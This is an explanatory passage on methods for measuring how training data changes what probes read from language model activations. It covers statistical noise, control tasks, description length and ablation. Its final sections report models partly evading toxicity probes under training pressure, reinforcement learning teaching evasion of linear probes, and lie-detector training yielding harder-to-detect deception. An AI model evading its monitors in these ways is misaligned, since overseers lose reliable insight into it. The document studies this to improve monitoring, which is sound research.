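Researchers often also vary the seed that splits the sentences into training and test sets. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) changed both this split and the probe's starting weights in each of three repeat experiments. The combined variation in scores is the right measure for judging whether a score would repeat, but it doesn't show which source of noise to reduce.

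Repeating a measurement on similar sentences can also give false confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports on probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. It scores them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of the AUC was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models. But for two models it was about 0.20 when the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on another.

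### The sample of test sentences

A probe's accuracy on 1,000 sentences is an estimate of its accuracy on all sentences of that kind. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ sentences, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 85% measured on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 1000}$, or about 1.1 percentage points. Of the 108 average dataset effects that Sahak and colleagues report for their two models, 73 are below 1.1 points, including 12 of the 46 significant ones.

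If each model had its own 1,000 test sentences, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. Using the same sentences for both reduces this error, because a sentence that both probes get wrong lowers both scores equally. Only sentences that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference.

Suppose the scores are 85% and 87%, and the probes disagree on 80 of the 1,000 sentences. The better probe is then right on 50 of these and the other on 30. McNemar's test, a standard test for such pairs, divides the squared difference between these counts by their sum:

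$$\chi^2 = \frac{(50-30)^2}{50+30} = 5$$

The p-value is about 0.03 when both scores come from the same test sentences, but the same scores from separate test sets would give about 0.2. Even with shared sentences, a test of 1,000 has only about a 60% chance of detecting a true difference of two points at this rate of disagreement. An 80% chance would take about 1,600 sentences for a two-point difference and about 6,300 for a one-point difference.

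McNemar's test only shows whether two particular models differ, and they might differ because of their seeds. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) cites a finding that changing only the fine-tuning seed changes about 8% of a model's predictions on MNLI, an inference dataset. So two models trained on the same data can disagree as often as the two in the example.

Sahak and colleagues' t-tests have the opposite weakness. All the runs share the same 1,000 test sentences, so a significant result means that the difference would probably recur with new seeds on those sentences, but not necessarily on others. For example, fine-tuning on MRPC lowered BERT's tense score by an average of 0.45 points, or between four and five sentences, with a p-value below 0.001. If the sample contained several uses of "put" or "read", which can be past or present, and the training made such verbs harder to classify, the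 score would drop with every seed. It might not drop on a different sample that contained none of these verbs.

Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both kinds of chance. It randomly draws new sets of seeds and test sentences from those the researcher used, allowing repeats, and recalculates the effect. After many such draws, the spread of the results shows how far the effect could vary with other seeds and other sentences. If each model trained with the dataset has a partner trained without it from the same pretrained model, the method draws the two together, which usually makes the estimate more precise. With only five seeds, the method somewhat understates the noise from training.

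Adding test sentences would often be the easiest improvement. Sahak and colleagues cut each SentEval task to a tenth of its size. A test set ten times as large would have reduced the standard error from 1.1 points to about 0.4 without any more fine-tuning.

### Estimating how much probing data is enough

Sahak and colleagues justify the smaller test sets by citing *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), among other sources, to argue that datasets of this size usually have enough statistical power. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8.

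Zhu and colleagues start with a small pilot study that compares two probing set-ups, such as the same tense probe on two models. If the scores are almost equal, they recommend repeating the pilot, because there may be no difference to find. Otherwise they halve the gap between the scores and calculate how many training sentences each probe needs to come within that distance of the best accuracy a probe of its kind could reach. Errors smaller than half the gap cannot reverse the order of the two set-ups.

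The calculation uses a generalisation bound, a formula from learning theory that limits how far a trained classifier can fall short of the best one available. For accuracy, with $n$ training sentences, a set of $|F|$ possible classifiers and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|F|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Zhu and colleagues set $\delta$ to $10^{-8}$ and count the possible classifiers. A linear probe on activation vectors with $D$ entries learns $D+1$ numbers, each of which can take $2^{32}$ values when stored in 32 bits. Zhu and colleagues put the total number of classifiers at $2^{32} \times (D+1)$. For vectors with 4,096 entries and 65,536 training sentences, the limit is then 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points.

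But this count is wrong because the choices multiply. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, not 40. The correct number of classifiers is $2^{32(D+1)}$, which raises the limit in this example to about 1.67. Accuracy can't be wrong by more than 1, so the corrected formula gives no information here. For BERT's vectors, with 768 entries, the limit is about 0.72, which is possible but too large to be useful for comparing datasets. Zhu and colleagues say that 40,000 training sentences would bring the limit down to 0.05 for the longer vectors, but with the correct count it would take about 73 million.

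Aiming for half the gap is still reasonable, but the recommended sample sizes no longer have a theoretical guarantee. They were also unstable before the correction. For one comparison, the recommended number of training sentences went from about 300,000 to 4.6 million and then down to 370,000 as the pilot grew, because the formula divides by the square of the observed gap. The formula also covers only how well the probe has learned from its training sentences, so the choice of test sentences adds further error.

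The power results do not depend on the bound. Zhu and colleagues estimated power by repeatedly sampling from their test sentences, applying McNemar's test to each sample and counting how often it found a significant difference. They did this for probes trained with several seeds.

| What they compared | Task | Gap in the pilots | Test sentences for a power of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before and after 200 training steps on scrambled text | Word order | 9 to 15 points | 256 |
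| BERT and GloVe, an older system with one fixed vector per word | Tense | 1 to 5 points | 4,096 (1,024 were too few) |
| A linear probe and a slightly more complex one, both on BERT | Word order | 1 to 2 points | More than 16,384 |

Zhu and colleagues always used four times as many training sentences as test sentences, so part of each gain may come from better-trained probes. They conclude that there is no real difference in the last comparison, though a very small one would give the same result.

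These results suggest that 1,000 test sentences are too few to measure small effects of training data. BERT and GloVe are very different systems, but 1,024 sentences were not enough to reliably distinguish them on tense, the task Sahak and colleagues used. Two models that differ by only one fine-tuning dataset may be much more similar than BERT and GloVe are.

### Running many tests

At the usual 5% level, one test in 20 gives a false positive when there is no effect. Sahak and colleagues do not report a correction for the number of tests they ran. Their 108 tests of average individual effects would produce about five false positives if no dataset had any effect, and their 270 tests of interactions would produce 13 or 14.

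They found 46 individual effects and 71 interactions, too many for chance in the choice of seeds to explain most of them. But up to a fifth of the significant interactions could be false, and nothing shows which ones.

The Holm-Bonferroni procedure limits the probability of even one false positive to 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With three tests, the limits are 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05. Once a p-value exceeds its limit, that result and all later ones count as not significant. With p-values of 0.010, 0.030 and 0.040, only the first is significant. The second exceeds its limit of 0.025, so the third also fails, although it is below its own limit of 0.05.

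To pass the procedure, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.00046 with 108 tests and 0.00019 with 270. Sahak and colleagues mark 33 of the individual effects and 10 of the interactions as having p-values below 0.001. Only these could pass, and some of them might fail, since the tables do not give exact values.

Such a strict standard also discards real effects, which is a problem when the subject is safety. A developer could treat the uncorrected results as a list of possible side effects and test those again with new seeds and new sentences. Naming a few important tests in advance also helps, because with five tests the smallest p-value only has to be below 0.01. Repetition across mixtures gives some protection against chance findings too. Sahak and colleagues required significant results in at least seven of ten reference states before calling an effect persistent. If a dataset had no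 effect and the tests were independent, the chance of this would be less than one in ten million. However, all ten comparisons used the same test sentences, so they could share an error.

Some methods cannot produce p-values small enough for a long list of tests. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes experiments that delete a direction from a model's activations and compare the damage with that from 500 random deletions. The smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. That is small enough for the paper's eight main tests, but 108 tests would need at least 2,159 random deletions.

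### Measuring what no effect looks like

Researchers can measure the noise directly, instead of relying on a formula, by fitting probes to data with no real pattern to learn. Li and Kim did this for probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 language models. They fitted each probe 100 times on different random samples of sentences, usually 1,600 at a time. They then fitted a second set, the null probes, in the same way but with the labels shuffled. A probe counted as successful only if its accuracies were significantly higher than those of the null probes after a Holm-Bonferroni correction.

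Li and Kim also required an average advantage of at least five points. With 100 runs in each group, even a difference of half a point can be statistically significant, and the random samples overlap, so the runs are less independent than the test assumes. They based the margin on probes of the word before a grammatical error, which should fail because nothing is wrong yet. In "These dogs likes to jump", for example, that word is "dogs". These probes gave results between −2.62 and +1.65 points, so five points was well outside the noise.

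*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison for interpretability methods in general. It stresses that researchers should report which null they used, because each null tests something different. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe scores when there is no pattern to learn, and using a model with random parameters shows how well it scores without anything the model learned in training. For a dataset effect, the most relevant null is a pair of models trained on the same data with different seeds. A developer who trains several such pairs and subtracts the scores within each pair can see how large a difference appears when no dataset has been added.

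### Computing conditions

The same model can produce slightly different activations for the same sentence from one run to the next. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the batch size, the number of inputs the computer processes together. The number format also affects the result, since 16-bit formats round more coarsely than 32-bit ones.

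Khatri tested whether 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters gave the same results when the batch size and number format changed. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment or text messages as spam or not spam. Khatri compared each probe's classification of each text between runs.

When the probes read activations from the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. Accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, or five reviews out of 1,066. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed no verdicts.

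Probes that read text generated by the model were less stable. A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model chooses, which may change everything after it. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size changed the token at position 20 in a quarter of the texts. At that position, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the generated text had diverged, compared with 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched. So almost all the changes came from differences in the text the probe read.

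At the twentieth token, 2.76% of all verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. These changes matter to someone who uses a probe to monitor individual conversations, but they largely cancel when measuring a dataset effect, which compares averages.

A developer can avoid most of the problem by running both models on the same fixed text, with the same batch size and number format. Some failures are more serious than rounding. One of Khatri's models, Gemma-3-4B, produced activations too large for another 16-bit format, float16, so most of the stored values were not valid numbers. Khatri excluded those runs.

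Khatri trained each probe only once, so he or she couldn't compare these changes with those from a new probe seed. Both tasks were also fairly easy, and verdicts may change more often on harder safety questions. When measuring a dataset's effect, rounding during training is a bigger concern than rounding when the probe is run on a prompt. Khatri cites earlier studies in which low-level differences in computation during training changed the results about as much as a new seed did. Two training runs with the same data and seed can therefore produce different models, so a developer needs repeated runs even when the seed is fixed.

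## Whether a probe measures the property it is named after

If a probe for dangerous requests actually detects the phrase "how to", repeating the measurement with new seeds will not reveal the error. Comparing two models will not cancel the error either if the new training data changed how prominent the phrase is in the activations.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned from them rather than what the language model encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "dog" gets the tag for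 adverbs, every "dog" counts as an adverb.

The language model never learned these random tags. A probe can only get them right by recognising the word and remembering its tag, so it has to guess for words missing from its training sentences. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

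| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A hidden layer lets a probe combine its inputs in more complicated ways. A layer of 1,000 units improved accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a point, but it let the probe memorise most of the random tags. Making the layer much smaller reliably helped, while dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not.

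Hewitt and Liang then compared two layers of ELMo. The linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from the first layer and 96.6% from the second, and earlier researchers had found similar differences. The probe's accuracy on random tags was also higher on the first layer, at 71.2% compared with 65.2%, so its higher part-of-speech score may not mean that the layer represents parts of speech better. The first layer is closer to the model's input, so individual words may be easier to identify from it, and knowing the word helps a lot in guessing its part of speech.

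The same thing could happen with two models. If a dataset makes individual words easier to identify, the score for parts of speech may rise without any improvement in how the model represents grammar. A dataset could also improve the representation of grammar while making words harder to identify, which could leave the score unchanged.

A developer can check for this by running the control task on both models. However, selectivity can rise simply because the probe gets worse at predicting the random tags. From ELMo's first layer to its second, selectivity rose by 5.4 points even though accuracy on the real tags fell, because accuracy on the random tags fell further. A dataset that only made words harder to identify from the model's representations would also raise selectivity.

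*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks, that activations cannot contain information about random labels. Its method, which prompts the language model itself to give the tag, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. A random tag depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word help with the control task, and the score is not due to the probe alone.

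### Control tasks for whole sentences

Control tasks suit properties of words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences. All nine tests that Sahak and colleagues used concern whole sentences, as do most safety probes. A sentence seldom appears in both the training and test data, so memorising its random label doesn't help a probe on the test data. In *Refit the Probe*, for example, probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of the 50% baseline on a two-answer task, while probes trained on the real labels scored nearly 100%. This shows that the real labels follow some pattern that the probe can find, but the pattern may not be the intended one.

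A more useful control shuffles the labels while preserving their link with the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early an activation came. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control. Their average advantage in AUC, a measure of how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones, was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

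A developer could do the same with sentence length in a tense test by shuffling the labels among sentences of similar length. This only works for cues the developer has thought of.

### Measuring the effort as well as the accuracy

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs a few hundred examples and a simple rule while the other needs thousands of examples and a large network. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a score that accounts for this difference.

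Suppose two people both have the activations for a set of sentences, but only one has the labels. That person sends the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is almost zero bits when $p$ is close to 1, and one bit when $p$ is 1/2.

In the online version of the method, the sender divides the labels into blocks. The first block costs the full price because neither person has a trained probe yet. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, and retrain it on everything sent so far. The total number of bits is the description length:

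$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels and $S$ is the number of blocks. The $i$-th block ends at example $t_i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on all examples up to that point. The $x$ values are activations and the $y$ values are their labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 sentences to label as past or present tense, in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The labels in the first block take 100 bits to encode. With one model, a probe trained on the first 100 sentences gives each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.8, and a probe trained on the first 400 gives each correct label in the third block a probability of 0.95. With another model, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.95.

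| Block | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sentences, no probe yet | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Next 300 | 97 bits | 221 bits |
| Last 600 | 44 bits | 44 bits |
| Total | 241 bits | 365 bits |

The final probes are equally accurate, but the description length shows that tense is easier to learn from the first model's activations.

Voita and Titov also used a variational version, which counts the cost of describing the probe itself:

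$$L = D(\beta, \alpha) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}\right]$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe. It measures how far the trained distribution of the probe's parameters, $\beta$, has moved from a distribution $\alpha$ that both people agreed on beforehand. The second term is the number of bits needed to send the labels using the probe. Training this kind of probe also removes units the probe doesn't need. On ELMo's first layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units in those layers for the real parts of speech, and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

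The two versions gave similar results. The table shows the online version, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Length for real tags | Length for random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for the random tags than for the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. The ranking of the first and second layers by description length was also the same for all five seeds, while their ranking by accuracy varied.

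The framework of Sahak and colleagues allows scores other than accuracy, so a developer could measure a dataset's effect on description length, in bits, using the same labelled examples for both models. This would help most where accuracy is already close to its maximum. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's upper layers with random ones, accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length rose by about half.

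Selectivity and description length can still disagree. Hewitt and Liang found ELMo's second layer more selective, but the real tags have a shorter description when the probe uses the first layer. Selectivity subtracts the accuracy a probe can achieve by identifying words, while description length is short whenever the labels are easy to learn, whether from word identity or any other cue. A misleading cue that is easy to learn will therefore produce a short description, and the score won't show that the probe relied on it.

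### The case for more powerful probes

Selectivity and description length both penalise complex probes. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for using the most complex probe available instead, if the aim is to estimate how much information about a property the activations contain. Their reason was that a probe that makes avoidable mistakes gives too low an estimate.

Pimentel and colleagues also proposed replacing control tasks with control functions. The researcher applies some function to the activations, for example one that discards a word's context, and measures how much information about the property is lost:

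$$G = I(z;h) - I(z;c(h))$$

where $I$ is the information that one quantity gives about another, $z$ is the property, $h$ is the activation and $c$ is the control function. Zhu and Rudzicz, who later worked with Sahak on the state-vector framework, found that control functions and control tasks are almost equivalent in both theory and practice.

The total amount of information in the activations is a poor basis for measuring dataset effects, though the argument about powerful probes is correct for someone who wants to know that total. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the original sentence fully recoverable. The activations then contain as much information about tense as before, since the tense follows from the sentence, so the dataset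 effect measured this way is zero however much the model has changed. A developer usually cares more about how easily the model's later layers could use the information, and a simple probe is a better guide to that, though it doesn't measure it directly.

Fixing one simple probe in advance can also mislead. If a dataset changes how a model encodes a property, so that only a probe with a hidden layer can read it, the linear probe's score falls although the information is still there. In later work, Pimentel and colleagues suggested that researchers report accuracy over a range of probe complexities. This would show whether models trained on different datasets differ at every level of complexity or only for the simplest probes.

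### Probes that respond to a cue

Even a simple, highly accurate probe can rely on a cue that usually accompanies the property. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe to separate malicious requests from harmless ones, using activations from one collection of each. When tested on other requests from the same two collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate for language models of various sizes.

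Most of these probes missed the majority of malicious requests in new collections. One probe, for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, scored 99.4% on the original collections but caught only 0.5% of the malicious requests in HarmBench, which was new to it. It correctly classified 94.6% of the requests in a new harmless collection, but only because it labeled nearly every request in both new collections harmless. Using larger language models did not solve the problem.

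To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite malicious requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing. The table shows the probes' accuracy on each kind of request for one collection, AdvBench.

| Requests | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
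|---|---|---|---|
| Original, malicious | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmless, original phrasing | 24.4% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| Harmless, new phrasing | 82.7% | 96.0% | 99.8% |

The probes classified most of the harmless requests as malicious when the requests kept the phrasing of malicious ones. Across all the collections and models, they classified between 8% and 37% of these requests correctly. They also reacted to individual words, and misclassified as malicious 40% to 80% of a set of innocent questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

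The probes' high initial scores could have come from differences in wording. A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases and has no access to the language model, usually scored above 95% on the original collections. The malicious and ordinary requests came from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources would also separate the classes.

The experiment shows that these probes could work without a representation of harm, but it doesn't rule out that language models have one. If a probe were trained on pairs of requests with the same phrasing, one harmful and one harmless, it could not use phrasing to tell them apart, but it might still be able to do so using some other signal.

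Such a cue can mislead a developer who is measuring how a dataset affects a model. Fine-tuning on a large set of "how to" questions could make that phrasing more prominent in the activations and raise the danger score without changing how the model represents danger. If phrasing alone is enough for 99% accuracy, the score may also stay at 99% after training on a dataset that ruins the model's ability to recognise harm.

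### Testing on new sources

Holding back a whole source of text is a stronger test than holding back random examples. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) applies this test to probes that estimate how well an essay's writer knows a foreign language. The study used 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine collections, and activations from seven models that turn text into vectors.

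They scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones. The average kappa was 0.587 when the training and test essays came from the same collections. It fell to 0.379 when they trained the probes on eight collections and tested them on the ninth.

The baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. The probes beat it by an average of 0.141 on familiar collections but by only 0.043 on new ones, so most of their advantage over these three crude measurements did not transfer.

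One possible reason for the drop is that a probe can often guess an essay's level by detecting its language. Of the 806 Italian essays, 96% are at the second or third of the levels used in the study, whereas all but one of the 488 essays in one of the English collections are at the third level or above. The collections also rate essays differently. Some use the average of several raters' judgments, while one uses the level of the student's course. Part of the drop may therefore come from labels that mean different things in different collections, which would reduce even a perfect probe's accuracy.

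A baseline like this helps to judge a single score, but it cannot correct a dataset effect. It uses only the text, which is the same for both models, so subtracting it lowers both scores by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged. The developer has to measure the effect separately on examples in which the cue and the property disagree, such as harmless requests with malicious phrasing. If the effect appears only when the two agree, the dataset has probably changed how the model represents the cue.

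### Information the model has no use for

A probe may correctly detect the property it is named after and still show little about how the model works. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether models encode information that their training task does not require. They trained small sentence models on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task.

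They compared the models trained only on past-tense pairs with others trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both groups for tense. Across four model designs, the probes scored between 80.4% and 82.9% after ordinary training and between 78.4% and 82.8% after past-tense training, where chance was 50%. They ran the same test for two other properties, whether the subject was singular or plural and whether the object was. For all three properties, scores fell by at most 2.6 points when the training data didn't require the model to use the property.

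The sorting was imperfect. The automatic method for finding past-tense sentences agreed with the probing labels only about 89% of the time, but the few missorted sentences are unlikely to explain scores this close. Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors, the tense score of the simplest model, which adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence, fell from 83.7% to 60.1%.

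Dataset effects avoid part of this problem. The word vectors belong to the reference state, so subtracting the score measured before training would keep a researcher from crediting the inference data with what the word vectors supplied. However, in tests with artificial data, Ravichander and colleagues also found that models encoded a property well above chance even though it was random noise for the task. A dataset can therefore raise a probe's score by adding information the model never uses.

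The opposite error, in which a probe misses a real change in behaviour, may matter more for safety. A model may already distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones internally before it learns to refuse them. Training on refusals could then teach it to use this information when it answers. A probe for danger would show almost no effect, even though the dataset had greatly changed the model's behaviour.

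### Removing the information

To test whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers can delete it from the activations. Elazar and colleagues called this amnesic probing in 2021. Barez and colleagues give the formula for one step:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}w$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ is the list of weights of a linear probe, and $\tilde{h}$ is the activation without the part that the probe reads.

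The tense probe in the earlier example has weights (2, 1, −1) and a constant of −0.5. For "The dog barked", the activation is (0.9, −0.2, 0.4), so $h^\top w$ is 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 1.2. The squared length of the weights is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Dividing 1.2 by 6 gives 0.2, and subtracting 0.2 times the weights from the activation leaves (0.5, −0.4, 0.6). The weighted sum is now zero, so only the constant remains. The same procedure makes the weighted sum zero for every other sentence, so the probe always answers "present".

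A new probe might still detect tense after the first direction is removed. The researchers therefore train another probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until a linear probe can no longer detect the property. *Refit the Probe* says in its subtitle that deleting a single direction "is not a necessity test", meaning it cannot show whether the model needs the information.

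Researchers can also remove the information about a property from a model's activations, run the rest of the model on the altered activations, and measure how much worse it performs. Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech and grammatical relations from a language model in this way, and found that some properties with high probe accuracy mattered little for predicting words. Giulianelli and colleagues had a more encouraging result in 2018, when they used a probe to adjust a model's activations and the model became better at matching verbs to singular and plural subjects in sentences designed to test this.

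If performance drops after a deletion, the cause may be the loss of the property or of something else stored in the same directions. Deleting the same number of random directions shows how much damage to expect from any deletion of that size, but not whether the chosen directions also contained other useful information. If performance doesn't change, another copy of the property may remain, perhaps in a form that linear probes can't detect.

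Activation patching tests whether the part of the activation that the probe reads is enough to influence the model's output. The researcher replaces that part with the same part from another sentence, rather than deleting it. For example, the tense component of "The dog barks" could be replaced with that of "The dog barked". If the model then continues in the past tense, the component is enough to influence the output. The result may depend on which layer and position in the text the researcher chooses.

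A developer could use these methods to study how a new dataset changes a model. They could remove the information a danger probe detects from both the original model and the model trained with the new dataset, then count how often each refuses dangerous requests. If refusals fell much more in the new model, the dataset probably made refusals depend on that information. The probe's accuracy might not show this effect. However, the same result could occur if the two models had different numbers of other copies of the information.

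Description length may offer a clue that takes less work to obtain. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property when it had a short description. This is only a correlation, so it cannot replace an intervention.

### Retraining the probe or keeping it fixed

Researchers can compare two models by training a new probe on each, as Sahak and colleagues did. This tests whether the property can still be read in the other model. To test whether it can be read in the same way as before, they can instead train a probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the other.

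Suppose fine-tuning only swapped the first two entries of every activation vector in the tense example. "The dog barked" would become (−0.2, 0.9, 0.4), and the fixed probe would compute −0.4 + 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.4 and wrongly classify the sentence as present tense. A retrained probe would learn the swapped weights and be as accurate as the original probe was before fine-tuning. The fixed probe's errors would suggest that the dataset had destroyed information about tense, but the retrained probe's accuracy would show that the information was still there.

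Barez and colleagues note that fine-tuning can rotate the directions that represent some features. Methods for finding new features in a fine-tuned model can then wrongly classify an old feature as new because its direction has changed.

Retraining the probe after fine-tuning the model can also miss an important change. If a developer monitors conversations with a fixed probe, fine-tuning that rotates the direction it reads may disable the monitor, even while a retrained probe still scores 99%. Later layers of the model may also depend on the old direction, though fine-tuning may adapt them at the same time.

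Comparing the weights of the old and new probes directly can be misleading. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) trained ten toxicity probes on the same model, each with a different sample of 500 comments. The average cosine similarity between their weights was 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That is an angle of about 76 degrees, even though the model had not changed. A large angle between two models' probes is therefore evidence of a change only if it exceeds the angle between probes from one model.

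### When the probe score becomes the target

A developer who finds a useful probe may want to train the model to improve its score on the probe. The score could then improve without the property improving. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people aim for it. Wehner and Fritz tested this with Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, and a collection of toxic online comments. Before training, the model gave toxic replies to between 22% and 23% of such comments.

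One set of experiments used preference tuning. The model wrote five replies to each comment, and either a text classifier or a probe picked the least toxic reply as the better example and the most toxic as the worse one. The other set fine-tuned the model on the toxic comments themselves and added a penalty whenever a probe detected toxicity in the activations. The experiments then measured the AUC of three kinds of probe: those used in training, held-out probes trained on separate data from the original model, and probes retrained on the finished model.

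| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning, classifier chooses | 11% | Not used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference tuning, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference tuning, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| The same with a penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
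| The same with a penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

When training used a penalty from one probe, that probe's score fell from 0.974 to 0.942, while retrained probes scored slightly higher than before. We would expect this if the model had partly evaded the probe. Toxicity was still easy to detect, but in slightly different directions, and the share of toxic replies hardly fell. A developer who looked only at the probe used in training might have thought the activations contained less information about toxicity.

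Wehner and Fritz suspect that the penalty mostly made the probe's scores smaller without changing their order. Such a change leaves the AUC the same but can lower a fixed probe's accuracy, because more of the toxic replies fall below its old threshold. Researchers who use a fixed probe should therefore also report its AUC or reset its threshold for each model.

By contrast, both the training probes and the held-out probes remained accurate after preference tuning on examples chosen by probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that tuning preserved the relevant information because the model had to learn the difference between replies that the probe had scored differently. This experiment is their closest to data curation, since the probe only selected text and no gradient passed through it.

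These results come from one seed and a small model, and the researchers measured toxicity on only 100 comments, so a difference of three percentage points is three replies. The 0.770 for retrained probes after classifier-based tuning is also hard to interpret. The researchers ran the probes on replies the model had written, and a less toxic model produces fewer toxic examples for training a new probe. The text changed along with the model, so the score may have fallen even if the model represented toxicity as before.

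Accuracy and AUC measure how well a probe distinguishes toxic from non-toxic replies, not how much toxicity there is. In the table, preference tuning with ten probes cut the share of toxic replies by about a third, yet the held-out probes could tell the two apart almost perfectly. A dataset effect of +5 points on a toxicity probe could therefore occur in a model that has become more toxic, less toxic or neither.

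Other researchers have seen stronger evasion. Wehner and Fritz cite experiments by Gupta and Jenner (2025) in which reinforcement learning taught models to evade ordinary linear probes, though some other types of probe resisted evasion. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at avoiding detection, depending on how the training is set up.

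Choosing the best-scoring of 50 candidate datasets favours any dataset that happens to shift the cue the probe relies on in the direction that improves the score, even if the probe is never used in training. Probes held out from the choice give some protection, but Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes had the same design as the training probes and got their labels from the same text classifier. If that classifier labels swearing as hostility, every probe may learn the same mistake. A better check would use labels from another source and examples in which the likely cues would give the wrong answer.

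## Whether probe scores predict how the model behaves

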